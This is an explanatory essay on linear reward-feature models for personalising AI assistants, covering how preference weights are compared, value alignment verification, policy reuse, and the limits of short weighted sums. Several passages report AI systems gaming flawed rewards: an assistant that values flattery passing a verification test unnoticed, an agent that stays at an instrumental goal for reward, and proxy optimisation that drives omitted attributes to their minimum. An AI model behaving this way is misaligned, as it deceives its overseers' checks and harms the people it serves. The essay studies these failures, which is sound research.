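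average of (w_A·z)(z·w_C) = w_A·Σw_C

In the same way, the variances are w_A·Σw_A and w_C·Σw_C. The correlation is therefore

ρ = w_A·Σw_C / √(w_A·Σw_A × w_C·Σw_C)

Suppose that brevity and warmth each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so that short responses tend to be warm. (Sourcing has no effect, since neither person gives it any weight.) Then w_A·Σw_C = 3, w_A·Σw_A = 8.2 and w_C·Σw_C = 1.8, so

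ρ = 3 / √(8.2 × 1.8) = 0.78

Ana and Carl agree more than the cosine suggests because they disagree only about warmth, and few of these pairs differ much in warmth without also differing in brevity. If the gaps follow bell curves, Ana and Carl would favour the same response in about 79% of pairs, compared with 70% if ρ were 0.6. With ρ = 0.78, EPIC's formula gives a distance of 0.33.

The cosine also depends on the units of the features. If the scale for warmth has units ten times finer, every warmth value is multiplied by 10 and every weight on warmth divided by 10. No prediction changes:

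| Scale for warmth | Ana's weights | Carl's weights | Cosine | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Ten times finer | (2, 0.1) | (2, −0.1) | 0.995 | 0.78 |
| Ten times coarser | (2, 10) | (2, −10) | −0.92 | 0.78 |

On the finer scale, Σ has entries of 1, 8 and 100, and w_A·Σw_C is still 3. More generally, if we replace φ with Rφ for any invertible matrix R, the weights become R⁻ᵀw and the covariance becomes RΣRᵀ. The matrices cancel:

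(R⁻ᵀw_A)·(RΣRᵀ)(R⁻ᵀw_C) = w_A·Σw_C

So ρ is unaffected by the rotation ambiguity, even though individual weights are not.

Estimating Σ from a sample of 10,000 responses takes 10,000 runs of the feature network, after which comparing any two people takes only a little arithmetic. Comparing 1,000 separate neural reward models on the same sample would take 10 million runs. The comparison still depends on which responses are in the sample, but developers can alter Σ to see how a different mix would change it, without running any network.

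A shared basis also rules out one kind of Mirage. Two people with equal weights have equal rewards for every possible response, including those nobody has sampled, and when their weights differ, their gaps differ by exactly (w_A − w_C)·z. However, comparing weights will not reveal a mistake in φ.

### Different bases and different lengths

The rotation ambiguity also means that weights from two separately trained feature maps are not directly comparable, even if the maps are equally good. For example, Carl's weights are (2, −1) on the original features, brevity and warmth, and (0.71, 2.12) on the remixed features from earlier, which are their scaled sum and difference. The cosine between the two vectors is −0.14, although both describe Carl's preferences.

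Aligning the bases solves this. Developers run both networks on the same responses and use linear regression to predict the second set of feature values from the first. If φ₂ = Rφ₁, then

w₂·φ₂ = w₂·Rφ₁ = (Rᵀw₂)·φ₁

so multiplying the second set of weights by Rᵀ converts them to the first basis. The regression's errors show how much of the second basis is missing from the first. A large error for a feature that matters to Carl means that his weights have no faithful translation, and the only option left is to compare rewards through their outputs.

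The length of w is harder to interpret than its direction, because the scale of fitted rewards depends on how consistently a person chooses. Someone with fitted weights of (4, 2, 0) might care twice as much as Ana about both qualities, or might have the same preferences and make fewer mistakes. The penalty used in fitting also affects the length. After Ana's three answers in the earlier example, her fitted vector was less than a third of its true length. The cosine and ρ ignore length, so they are safer for comparing vectors than straight-line distance.

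LoRe's weights always sum to 1, but this does not remove the problem. With the features 3 × brevity, 3 × warmth and −3 × warmth, Ana's weights are (2/3, 1/3, 0). If she chose half as consistently, her effective reward would be brevity plus half of warmth, and her weights would be (1/3, 5/12, 1/4), with most of the weight on the two warmth features cancelling out. The cosine between the two weight vectors is 0.82, which looks like a change of taste, but ρ is exactly 1.

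### Grouping people and finding where they disagree

To group people with similar tastes, developers can multiply each person's weight vector by the square root of Σ. The ordinary cosine between the new vectors equals ρ, so standard clustering methods work on them. Gleave and colleagues suggest clustering reward models in a similar way and trusting larger clusters more, because several methods produced the same answer. That reasoning suits different estimates of one true reward but doesn't apply to people, since a small group with unusual tastes is not mistaken.

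Noisy weights can also produce false groups. In the earlier worked example, each feature adds an estimation error equal to 2/n of the variation between people, where n is the number of answers per fit. With three features, two independent fits of the same person would have an expected correlation of about 1/(1 + 6/n). The correlation is 0.87 with 40 answers per fit but only 0.63 with 10, so a developer could easily mistake one person for two with different tastes.

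Ana and Carl disagree only about warmth, and we can work out from their weights when this leads to different choices. Ana's gap is twice the brevity difference plus the warmth difference, and Carl's is twice the brevity difference minus the warmth difference. These gaps have opposite signs, meaning Ana and Carl prefer different responses, exactly when the warmth difference is more than twice the brevity difference, ignoring signs. Of the three pairs in the earlier example, only pair 3 meets this condition. A team could use the condition to find prompts where one default response can't serve both people.

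### Checking an agent's reward with a few questions

The same geometry can show whether an AI agent's values match a person's. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this check to a driving test, with a short set of questions that would work for any agent. The paper assumes that the person's and the agent's rewards are linear in the same features, with weights w and w′, and that the agent always acts optimally for its own reward.

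For each situation, a matrix Δ has rows that compare an action that is best for the person with one that is not. Each row is the expected feature totals that follow the first action minus those that follow the second. If every entry of Δw′ is positive, where w′ is the agent's reward weights, then every policy that is optimal for the agent is also optimal for the person. Linear programming removes the many redundant rows.

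How the tester applies this depends on what they can find out about the agent:

- If they can read w′, they multiply it by Δ, and no questions are needed.
- If the agent reports its reward for any state they name, at most d reports are enough to solve for w′.
- If the agent only compares two courses of action, each answer checks one inequality, and the tester chooses comparisons that together cover the rows of Δ.
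- If they can only watch what the agent does, they cannot be certain, because it may act differently the next time it is in the same state.

In one example, a grid has green squares worth 50, white squares worth −1 and blue squares, which represent water, worth −50. Two comparisons are enough to verify any agent. They check whether it prefers reaching a green square to continuing across white ones, and whether it prefers crossing white squares to crossing blue ones.

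The team also tried a driving simulator in which the tester has to infer the person's weights from up to 100 comparisons. With simulated people, the best tests identified aligned and misaligned rewards with 100% accuracy, and one of these needed only six questions. In a pilot with real people's answers, accuracy was 72%.

Suppose we want to check whether an assistant shares Ana's preferences, using the three pairs from earlier. An assistant with Carl's weights agrees with Ana on pairs 1 and 2 but not on pair 3, so it fails. One with weights of (2, 0, 0) passes all three, even though it gives warmth no weight. Passing guarantees agreement only on pairs whose feature differences (Ana's choice minus the alternative) are sums of positive multiples of the tested differences. To catch the second assistant, we would need a pair in which the warmer response is slightly longer.

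Verifying an agent can take fewer questions than learning a reward. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments are enough to verify an agent for every environment with the same states and reward, whereas the number needed to learn a reward grows with the number of states and the precision required. But their proof assumes the tester can build any environment and see the agent's entire policy in it, which nobody can do with a language model.

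The assumption of shared features is the weakest part when the agent is a neural network. Brown and colleagues point out that the features can themselves be learned, and that an approximate match may still give a useful test. But an assistant that also values flattery can pass every question if no test pair varies in flattery. An agent trained on the Mirage reward could pass in the same way.

### Reusing a policy with new weights

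So far the weights have been used to predict choices, but an assistant also has to act on them. The linear form allows several alternatives to training a separate policy for each person, which would cancel most of the saving in storage.

The first comes from reinforcement learning, where Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, used the same weighted sum nine years before the reward-feature model. For a policy π, they define the successor features ψ(s, a) as the expected discounted total of each feature when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. The value of that action under any weights is

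Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

This is the identity behind Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for simulated driving, applied to each action. It separates what will happen, which ψ describes, from how desirable it is, which the weights determine. When the weights change, we can re-evaluate an old policy with a single multiplication of its ψ by the new weights.

Suppose we have one policy trained for Carl, with expected totals of 0.9 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth, and one trained for Mia, with 0.3 and 0.8. Under Ana's weights, Carl's policy is worth 2.0 and Mia's 1.4, so Carl's suits her better. The agent can also choose again in every state, by taking the action with the highest value under any of the stored policies. The 2016 work proves that this combined policy does at least as well as the best stored one, apart from estimation error. If every estimate of Q is within ε of the truth, the shortfall is at most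 2ε/(1 − γ), or 40ε when γ is 0.95. The combined policy can do worse than one trained for the new weights, and this loss can grow as the new weights get further from the nearest weights that already have a policy. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) notes that the approach works well only if the reward is linear in the features.

For language models, best-of-n selection is simpler. The model writes n responses, the feature network computes φ for each one, and the assistant returns the response with the largest w·φ. Only w differs between people, so the same responses and feature values can be reused for any number of people who send the same prompt.

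The gain from choosing the best of n responses grows slowly with n. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 4 responses is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77 above and the best of 40 is 2.16 above. If an assistant chooses for Carl using Ana's weights, his gain is multiplied by ρ. With 16 responses and ρ = 0.78, he gets 1.38 standard deviations instead of 1.77. That loss from sharing her profile may be small enough for a developer to accept. Selection can't help, though, if none of the n responses has the quality a person wants.

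The third approach combines several language models as they write. Developers often train a model to maximise reward while penalising departures from the original model, π_ref. For a single feature φ_j, the best possible result is

π_j(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(φ_j(x, y)/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If a person's weights sum to 1, as they do in LoRe, the best model for that person is

π_w(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ × … × π_d(y|x)^w_d

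because the powers of π_ref multiply to give π_ref and the exponents add up to w·φ/λ. Developers can therefore train d models once and mix their probabilities for each new person. Suppose that a model trained for brevity gives one of two responses a probability of 80%, and a model trained for warmth gives it 30%. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the mixture gives it 66%.

The formula is exact for whole responses. A practical system would mix the probabilities one token at a time, which is an approximation, and running d models takes about d times as much computation per token. Bose and colleagues cite earlier methods that can serve any set of weights using one model per reward. One of these avoids the extra computation by averaging the models' parameters. Their experiments measure only how well LoRe predicts choices, not the quality of the resulting text.

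They also describe a version that skips the reward network. It replaces each feature with λ log(π_j(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which is the feature that π_j would be optimal for, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Minimizing the usual loss then trains the d language models and everyone's weights together. A new person still needs only d numbers, but each feature is now a language model that developers have to train and store.

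## What a short weighted sum leaves out

Best-of-n selection, reinforcement learning and model mixing all steer an assistant towards responses with a high w·φ. If the sum omits something a person cares about, or gives it the wrong form, these methods also steer the assistant towards responses whose scores are too high.

### Missing features

Suppose Omar puts a weight of 1 on brevity and 2 on sourcing, but φ measures only brevity and warmth. Well-sourced answers tend to be long, so suppose also that brevity and sourcing each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.6. The fitted weight on brevity then absorbs part of sourcing's effect and changes from 1 to 1 + 2 × (−0.6) = −0.2. The rest of sourcing's effect looks like inconsistency in Omar's choices, which shrinks the weight to about −0.14. His profile therefore shows a slight preference for long answers, even though he likes short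 ones.

This profile predicts Omar's choices reasonably well when long answers have sources. An assistant that optimises the profile breaks this link between length and sources, because padding is the easiest way to make an answer longer. Each unit of padding lowers the answer's value to Omar by 1 and adds no sources.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses when optimising an incomplete reward does harm. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better, but the attributes compete for limited resources. An AI system maximises a proxy reward that covers only some of these attributes and increases with each one it covers. If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because if one were any higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an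 attribute that the proxy rewards.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which gains in the included attributes eventually fail to make up for losses in the omitted ones: for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that going too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Optimising any fixed incomplete proxy then eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, a system can fully optimise at least one incomplete proxy without making utility fall indefinitely.

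One example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy covers only revenue and quality, which each start at 1, while diversity and well-being each start at 7, so utility starts at 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, the proxy rises continuously, but utility rises only to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero.

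Utility is a plain sum here, so the harm comes from the constraint, under which each further gain in revenue requires giving up more of something else. If the constraint were linear too, the theorem would not apply. The theorem also concerns optimisation without limit. Choosing the best of 16 responses is much milder optimisation and may stop while utility is still rising.

Even a small reward for the wrong thing can do harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that give some reward to an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards what the person wants. In its main example, the agent gets a large reward for reaching the real goal but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so its average reward is low. With even a small reward for the instrumental goal, the agent can do better by staying there than by going on to the real goal.

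Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two repairs. In the first, the system keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, so any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. However, it is hard to hold constant a long list of attributes that nobody has written down. In the second, the person keeps revising the proxy to cover the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. Small enough steps then always help, as long as the system wastes nothing. Without that assumption, the only safe choice is to switch the system off immediately.

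Combining the two repairs leads to the best possible state under some further conditions on curvature. At each step, the proxy has to include only two attributes, the ones that add the most and the least utility per unit of resources. So a very short reward can be enough if somebody keeps changing which features it contains.

### Teaching a feature directly

To revise its features, a robot needs a way to add new ones. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) have people teach the robot a feature separately from the reward. In their example, a robot arm carries a cup and has no feature for its distance from a laptop. The person places the arm above the laptop, where the feature's value is highest, and then guides it away until the distance seems safe. They call this movement a feature trace.

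The person never has to score a state numerically. The feature should fall along the trace, so each earlier state should score higher than every later one. Ten recorded states therefore give 45 comparisons. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, and the robot then learns the feature's weight from demonstrations or corrections. In one version, the robot starts with some known features and asks for traces when it detects that those features are incomplete.

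On a real robot arm, the learned features closely resembled the intended ones. When one feature was missing, adding it this way gave a reward that generalised better than a deep network trained on the known features and the raw state. Teaching every feature from scratch also usually beat the deep network, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features, which they did in an online simulation because of the pandemic.

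Traces suit a robot because a person can move it smoothly from states with more of a quality to states with less. For text, the nearest equivalent would be several drafts of the same answer, ranked from best to worst on a quality such as sourcing.

As described earlier, Katz and colleagues added a small neural network for each driver to the hand-coded features, so nobody has to name the missing feature. Each network had four inputs and 100 hidden units but only 70 training comparisons, so they trained it 40 times and kept the five versions that did best on another 30 comparisons. Adding a second neural feature helped little because the features turned out to be redundant.

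The new feature made the reward function harder to interpret. The researchers could view the feature only in slices, by varying one input while fixing the other three. In one slice for the first participant, it peaked sharply when the car drove straight ahead. But the model already had a hand-coded feature for heading, so the weight on the hand-coded feature no longer gave the full effect of heading on the reward.

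### Features that vary together

The weights of two features are hard to tell apart when the features are near-duplicates, such as brevity and conciseness, or when they are quite different but the data never separates them. If every warm answer is also long, someone who likes warmth and someone who likes length get the same profile.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a problem of causal inference. They want to predict what a person would choose if a response were warmer and otherwise the same. They give four conditions that together make this possible for texts outside the training data:

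- The recorded choice is the one the person would make for that pair.
- Nothing that influences which pairs a person sees also influences what they prefer.
- The features capture everything about the texts that affects the reward.
- Every combination of feature values has some chance of appearing in the data.

The last condition is called overlap. It fails completely when two features always vary together. If they usually but not always vary together, the data can still separate them in principle, but only with many more comparisons.

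To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated choices from a reward of ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following and trained ordinary reward models on the texts without the scores. The table gives percent accuracy on new examples for different correlations between the two qualities in the training data.

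| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data with the same correlation | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| Test data with a negative correlation | 64.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 57.8 |

An ordinary test would hardly reveal the problem, because accuracy falls by only 1.7 points in the first row, compared with 6.7 in the second. Correlation in the training data explains only some of the gap between the rows, which is already 4.8 points without it. The rest arises because rewards differ less, and choices are harder to predict, when the two qualities favor different responses. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the third column is close to normal practice.

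Overlap can also fail when different people write different kinds of prompts. Doctors ask more technical questions than other users and may also prefer more technical answers. If people judge only responses to their own prompts, as PRISM's participants did, it is hard to separate a person's preference for technical answers from the effect of asking technical questions.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this with HH-RLHF, where some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, each on different kinds of prompt. They created artificial labels for the missing combinations of objective and prompt type, then varied how closely the two matched. When the match was perfect, none of their three models reached 55% accuracy on the new combinations. Accuracy improved as the match weakened.

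The weakest of the three models took the objective as another input. A model with one shared network and a separate output for each objective, a layout similar to the reward-feature model's, did significantly better. Adding a second network trained to predict the objective from the shared features, while training the shared network to prevent this, helped further. But all three models used each labeller's objective, and developers usually don't know a user's.

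Changing the model cannot create combinations that are missing from the data. The researchers therefore recommend assigning prompts at random and varying one quality at a time. For Omar, that would mean showing him long answers without sources and short answers with them.

### Preferences that depend on context

Suppose Mia's weight on warmth is 2 in personal conversations and 0 for technical questions. If half of her comparisons come from each setting and the two responses always differ by one unit of warmth, the best single weight is about 0.8. With that weight, the predicted chance that she chooses the warmer response is 69% in both settings, but the true chance is 88% in personal conversations and 50% for technical questions.

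A feature for how personal the prompt is would not help, because both responses have the same prompt and the feature cancels. Warmth multiplied by how personal the prompt is would work. If everyone's taste for warmth depended on the prompt in the same way, this product could replace the original feature. Everyone would still have the same number of weights, since

w × g(x) × warmth(x, y) = w × [g(x) × warmth(x, y)]

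where g(x) is the shared effect of the prompt. If people differ in how context affects them, some need separate weights for each context. With two contexts, this doubles the number of weights and therefore roughly doubles the estimation error.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, learn such effects for robots. A robot's distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot and is irrelevant when it is off. For each base feature φᵢ, a small network takes the feature's value and the full state s and outputs a calibrated feature φᵢ′. The reward is a weighted sum of these:

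R(s) = Σ θᵢ φᵢ′(φᵢ(s), s)

To train each network, the robot shows a person two states and asks which one better respects the network's feature. The person can also answer that the two are equal, which lets the robot learn that distance from a cold stove doesn't matter.

The team tested this with simulated people in three tabletop tasks, in which the arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The baseline methods learned a shared representation from ordinary preferences over whole states. After this first stage, learning a new reward to the same accuracy took about a tenth as many preference comparisons with calibrated features as with the baselines. With only 5 to 10 comparisons, rewards learned with calibrated features were up to 15% more accurate.

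The largest gains came from a favourable test, in which only one feature depended on context, the method was told which one, and all 100 first-stage questions were about it. The advantage was smaller when all three features depended on context. The true rewards were also weighted sums of calibrated features, which is the form the method assumes. Even so, the learned features sometimes stayed relevant when they should not have, for instance when the stove was off.

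Twelve people then taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness and a stove's heat should affect the distance it keeps. They rated every calibrated version above the original feature. Ratings improved as the number of answers went from 25 to 50 and levelled off by 100. Six people had much the same preference about sharp utensils, but the other six had five different ones. So a shared calibration would not suit everyone, and a personal one means training and storing a network for each person. The study measured participants' ratings and did not test whether the features predicted their later choices.

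The result is still fairly readable. The weight θᵢ gives the importance of a concept such as safety around hot objects, and a developer can plot each calibrated feature for a cold stove and a hot one. But interpreting the function this way requires base features that people understand, and the plots show only the contexts someone thought to check.

The alternative is to keep the same features and let the weights depend on the prompt, as ArmoRM does. *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one network to infer a distribution over objective weights from the prompt and another to infer a distribution over features of the response. The objectives are instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, the four qualities rated in UltraFeedback. A learned decoder combines the weights and features into a score.

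With a 4-billion-parameter language model, this raised accuracy on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback from 89.0% for a conventional reward model to 92.4%. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench rose from 76.7% to 85.4%, the largest gain of the four categories. A shift in the weights on harmful prompts could explain this gain, but the researchers did not check for one.

The named weights contributed little to the improvement. When Liu and colleagues removed the training term that ties each weight to a named objective, accuracy hardly changed. They describe the term's main benefit as interpretability, but its target is questionable. The target for each prompt comes from the preferred response's scores on the four qualities. If that response is honest but unhelpful, the network learns to weight honesty heavily for that prompt, even if the person would have liked more help. The decoder also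 doesn't have to split the score into one term per objective, so a reader who knows the weights still can't work out what each objective contributed.

### Preferences with a best amount

Many people want an answer that is neither too short nor too long. A linear reward with a single feature for length always favours either longer or shorter answers, so it cannot represent a preference for 200 words over both 100 and 400.

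Psychologists have long used ideal-point models for such tastes. Clyde Coombs proposed that each person has an ideal point in a space of possible options and prefers whichever option is closer to it. With length ℓ in hundreds of words and an ideal of a, the reward could be

−(ℓ − a)² = −ℓ² + 2aℓ − a²

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in comparisons. What remains is a weighted sum of two features, ℓ and ℓ², with weights 2a and −1. For someone who wants 200 words, the weights are (4, −1):

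| Length in words | ℓ | ℓ² | 4ℓ − ℓ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 200 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 400 | 4 | 16 | 0 |

The same algebra works in any number of dimensions. Suppose f(x, y) places a response in a d-dimensional space, and a person's reward is minus the squared distance from their ideal point. This reward is linear in f and one extra feature, ‖f‖². The extra feature has the same weight for everyone, so a new person still needs only d weights.

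How much length must be transformed depends on whether the ideal length varies by task or by person. If everyone wants 200 words, a single feature for the distance from 200 is enough. If the ideal depends on the task, φ can measure the distance from the right length for each prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of summaries, which should ideally be more concise than creative writing. If the ideal differs between people, the model needs both ℓ and ℓ². These two features are hard to tell apart because they are highly correlated (0.98 for lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words). Subtracting the average length before squaring removes the correlation in this case.

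Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, brought ideal points to reward models. Their Model A works as described earlier, scoring a response by its distance from a person's mixture of prototypes. The mixture's weights are non-negative and sum to 1. In Model B, the ideal depends on the prompt, and an inner product replaces the distance. For a response y, the score is

f(y) · Σ wₖgₖ(x) = Σ wₖ [f(y)·gₖ(x)]

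where gₖ maps the prompt to the ideal of prototype k. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of features, with the same constraint on the weights as in LoRe. Model B is therefore a linear reward with prompt-dependent features, and it no longer has a best amount in the sense of a distance.

Model B also produced the strongest results. Chen and colleagues added colour filters to images to create two groups with different tastes. In the most extreme version of this test, Model B correctly predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model that assumed one shared taste. On people's unaltered choices between generated images, Model B correctly predicted 71.1% and Model A 69.3%.

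On Reddit TLDR, Model A's accuracy for people in the training data was 59.3% with one prototype and 59.7% with five, so allowing for different tastes hardly helped. The judges had followed strict instructions, which may have removed most of their differences. None of these experiments compares distance from an ideal point with a plain weighted sum of the same features, so they are not evidence that ideal points predict people's choices better.

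### Decision trees

A decision tree handles both context and thresholds in a form that people can read. It applies a series of tests, such as whether the prompt is personal and then whether the response is warm, and each path ends in a leaf with a fixed reward. In the earlier work on simulated aircraft, Bewley and colleagues learned trees with about 20 leaves from 1,000 comparisons. They measured how much worse an aircraft flew with the learned reward than with the true one, as a share of the loss from flying at random. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) gives formulas for the true rewards in the three aircraft tasks.

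| Task | True reward | Loss with neural network | Loss with tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow another aircraft | Weighted sum of three features | 0% | 12% |
| Chase another aircraft | Includes an ideal distance and a minimum altitude | −3% | 4% |
| Land | 15 terms, four of them thresholds | 1.4% | 5% |

The trees did worst on the task with the linear reward. A tree can only approximate a linear function in steps, while a weighted sum represents this one exactly with three numbers. The researchers suggest that trees catch up with neural networks as the true reward becomes less linear, but three tasks are too few to establish this.

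One tree from the chase task had 17 leaves. It recovered the altitude limit of 50, and only 8 of 500 flights went below that altitude. It did not recover the ideal distance of 20, since the smallest distance in any of its rules was 43.3. It also used features that were not part of the true reward. A person reading the tree could see these successes and errors, and could trace one badly placed reward to a single moment in one training flight. But the tree was readable partly because the researchers had worked with aerospace engineers to define its 30 input features.

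*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) removed the need for such features by learning trees directly from raw inputs, including images. Each question in a tree gives a probability of going left or right, so gradient descent can train the whole tree. The reward is an average of the leaf values, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf.

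Their simplest test shows how a readable reward can reveal features that the data did not separate. The task was to balance a pole on a cart while keeping the cart on a track. In the training data, the pole nearly always fell long before the cart left the track, so the comparisons contained little information about the cart's position. The learned tree had four leaves and split mostly on the pole's angle. An agent trained on it scored 191 out of 200 from the usual starting position but only 9 from near the edge of the track, where an agent trained on the true reward scored 172. A neural reward model had the same fault, and an agent trained on it scored 21 from near the edge. The researchers could see the fault by reading the tree, but they had to train an agent to find it in the neural model.

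On Atari games, the tree for Breakout rewarded screens with missing bricks instead of the act of hitting a brick. The tree for Beam Rider gave no reward for destroying an enemy ship, apparently because the screen flashes yellow both when a ship is destroyed and when the player loses a life. Kalra and Brown spotted both mistakes before training an agent. But agents trained on the trees typically scored well below those trained on a neural reward model. Using only the most probable leaf makes a reward easy to trace, but averaging over all the leaves tended to work better on complex tasks. Larger trees, even those with only four levels of questions, were also hard to follow.

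A tree can also serve as a feature map. If everyone shares the same questions and only the leaf values are personal, the reward is a weighted sum with one feature per leaf. Each feature is the probability that a response reaches that leaf, or 1 or 0 if the tree gives definite answers. A tree with 17 leaves has 17 weights per person, and a comparison provides information only about the leaves that the two responses reach. Personalising the questions too would require far more answers from each person, and two people's trees would no longer be comparable number by number.

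### Putting the non-linearity into the features

A linear reward can represent the preferences in these objections because it only has to be linear in φ, and φ can be any function. Products, squares, calibrated features and leaves are all examples. But the same argument would let φ include Ana's entire reward function as one feature with a weight of 1. The reward would then be linear and perfectly accurate, but her weight would explain nothing about her preferences.

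The drawbacks of non-linearity depend on how developers add it. Products and squares of named features keep their meaning, but there are many of them. Six features have 15 products and 6 squares, so adding them all raises the number of weights from 6 to 27 and multiplies the estimation error by about 4.5. Keeping most of the new terms in the shared part of the reward avoids most of that increase in error.

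A network trained on people's choices can find interactions that nobody listed, but Wedgwood and colleagues' comparison suggests that few of its features will be readable. Developers can instead keep the named features and add one learned feature for whatever those miss, as Katz and colleagues did. They can then compare accuracy with and without the learned feature to see how much the model depends on something they can't read.
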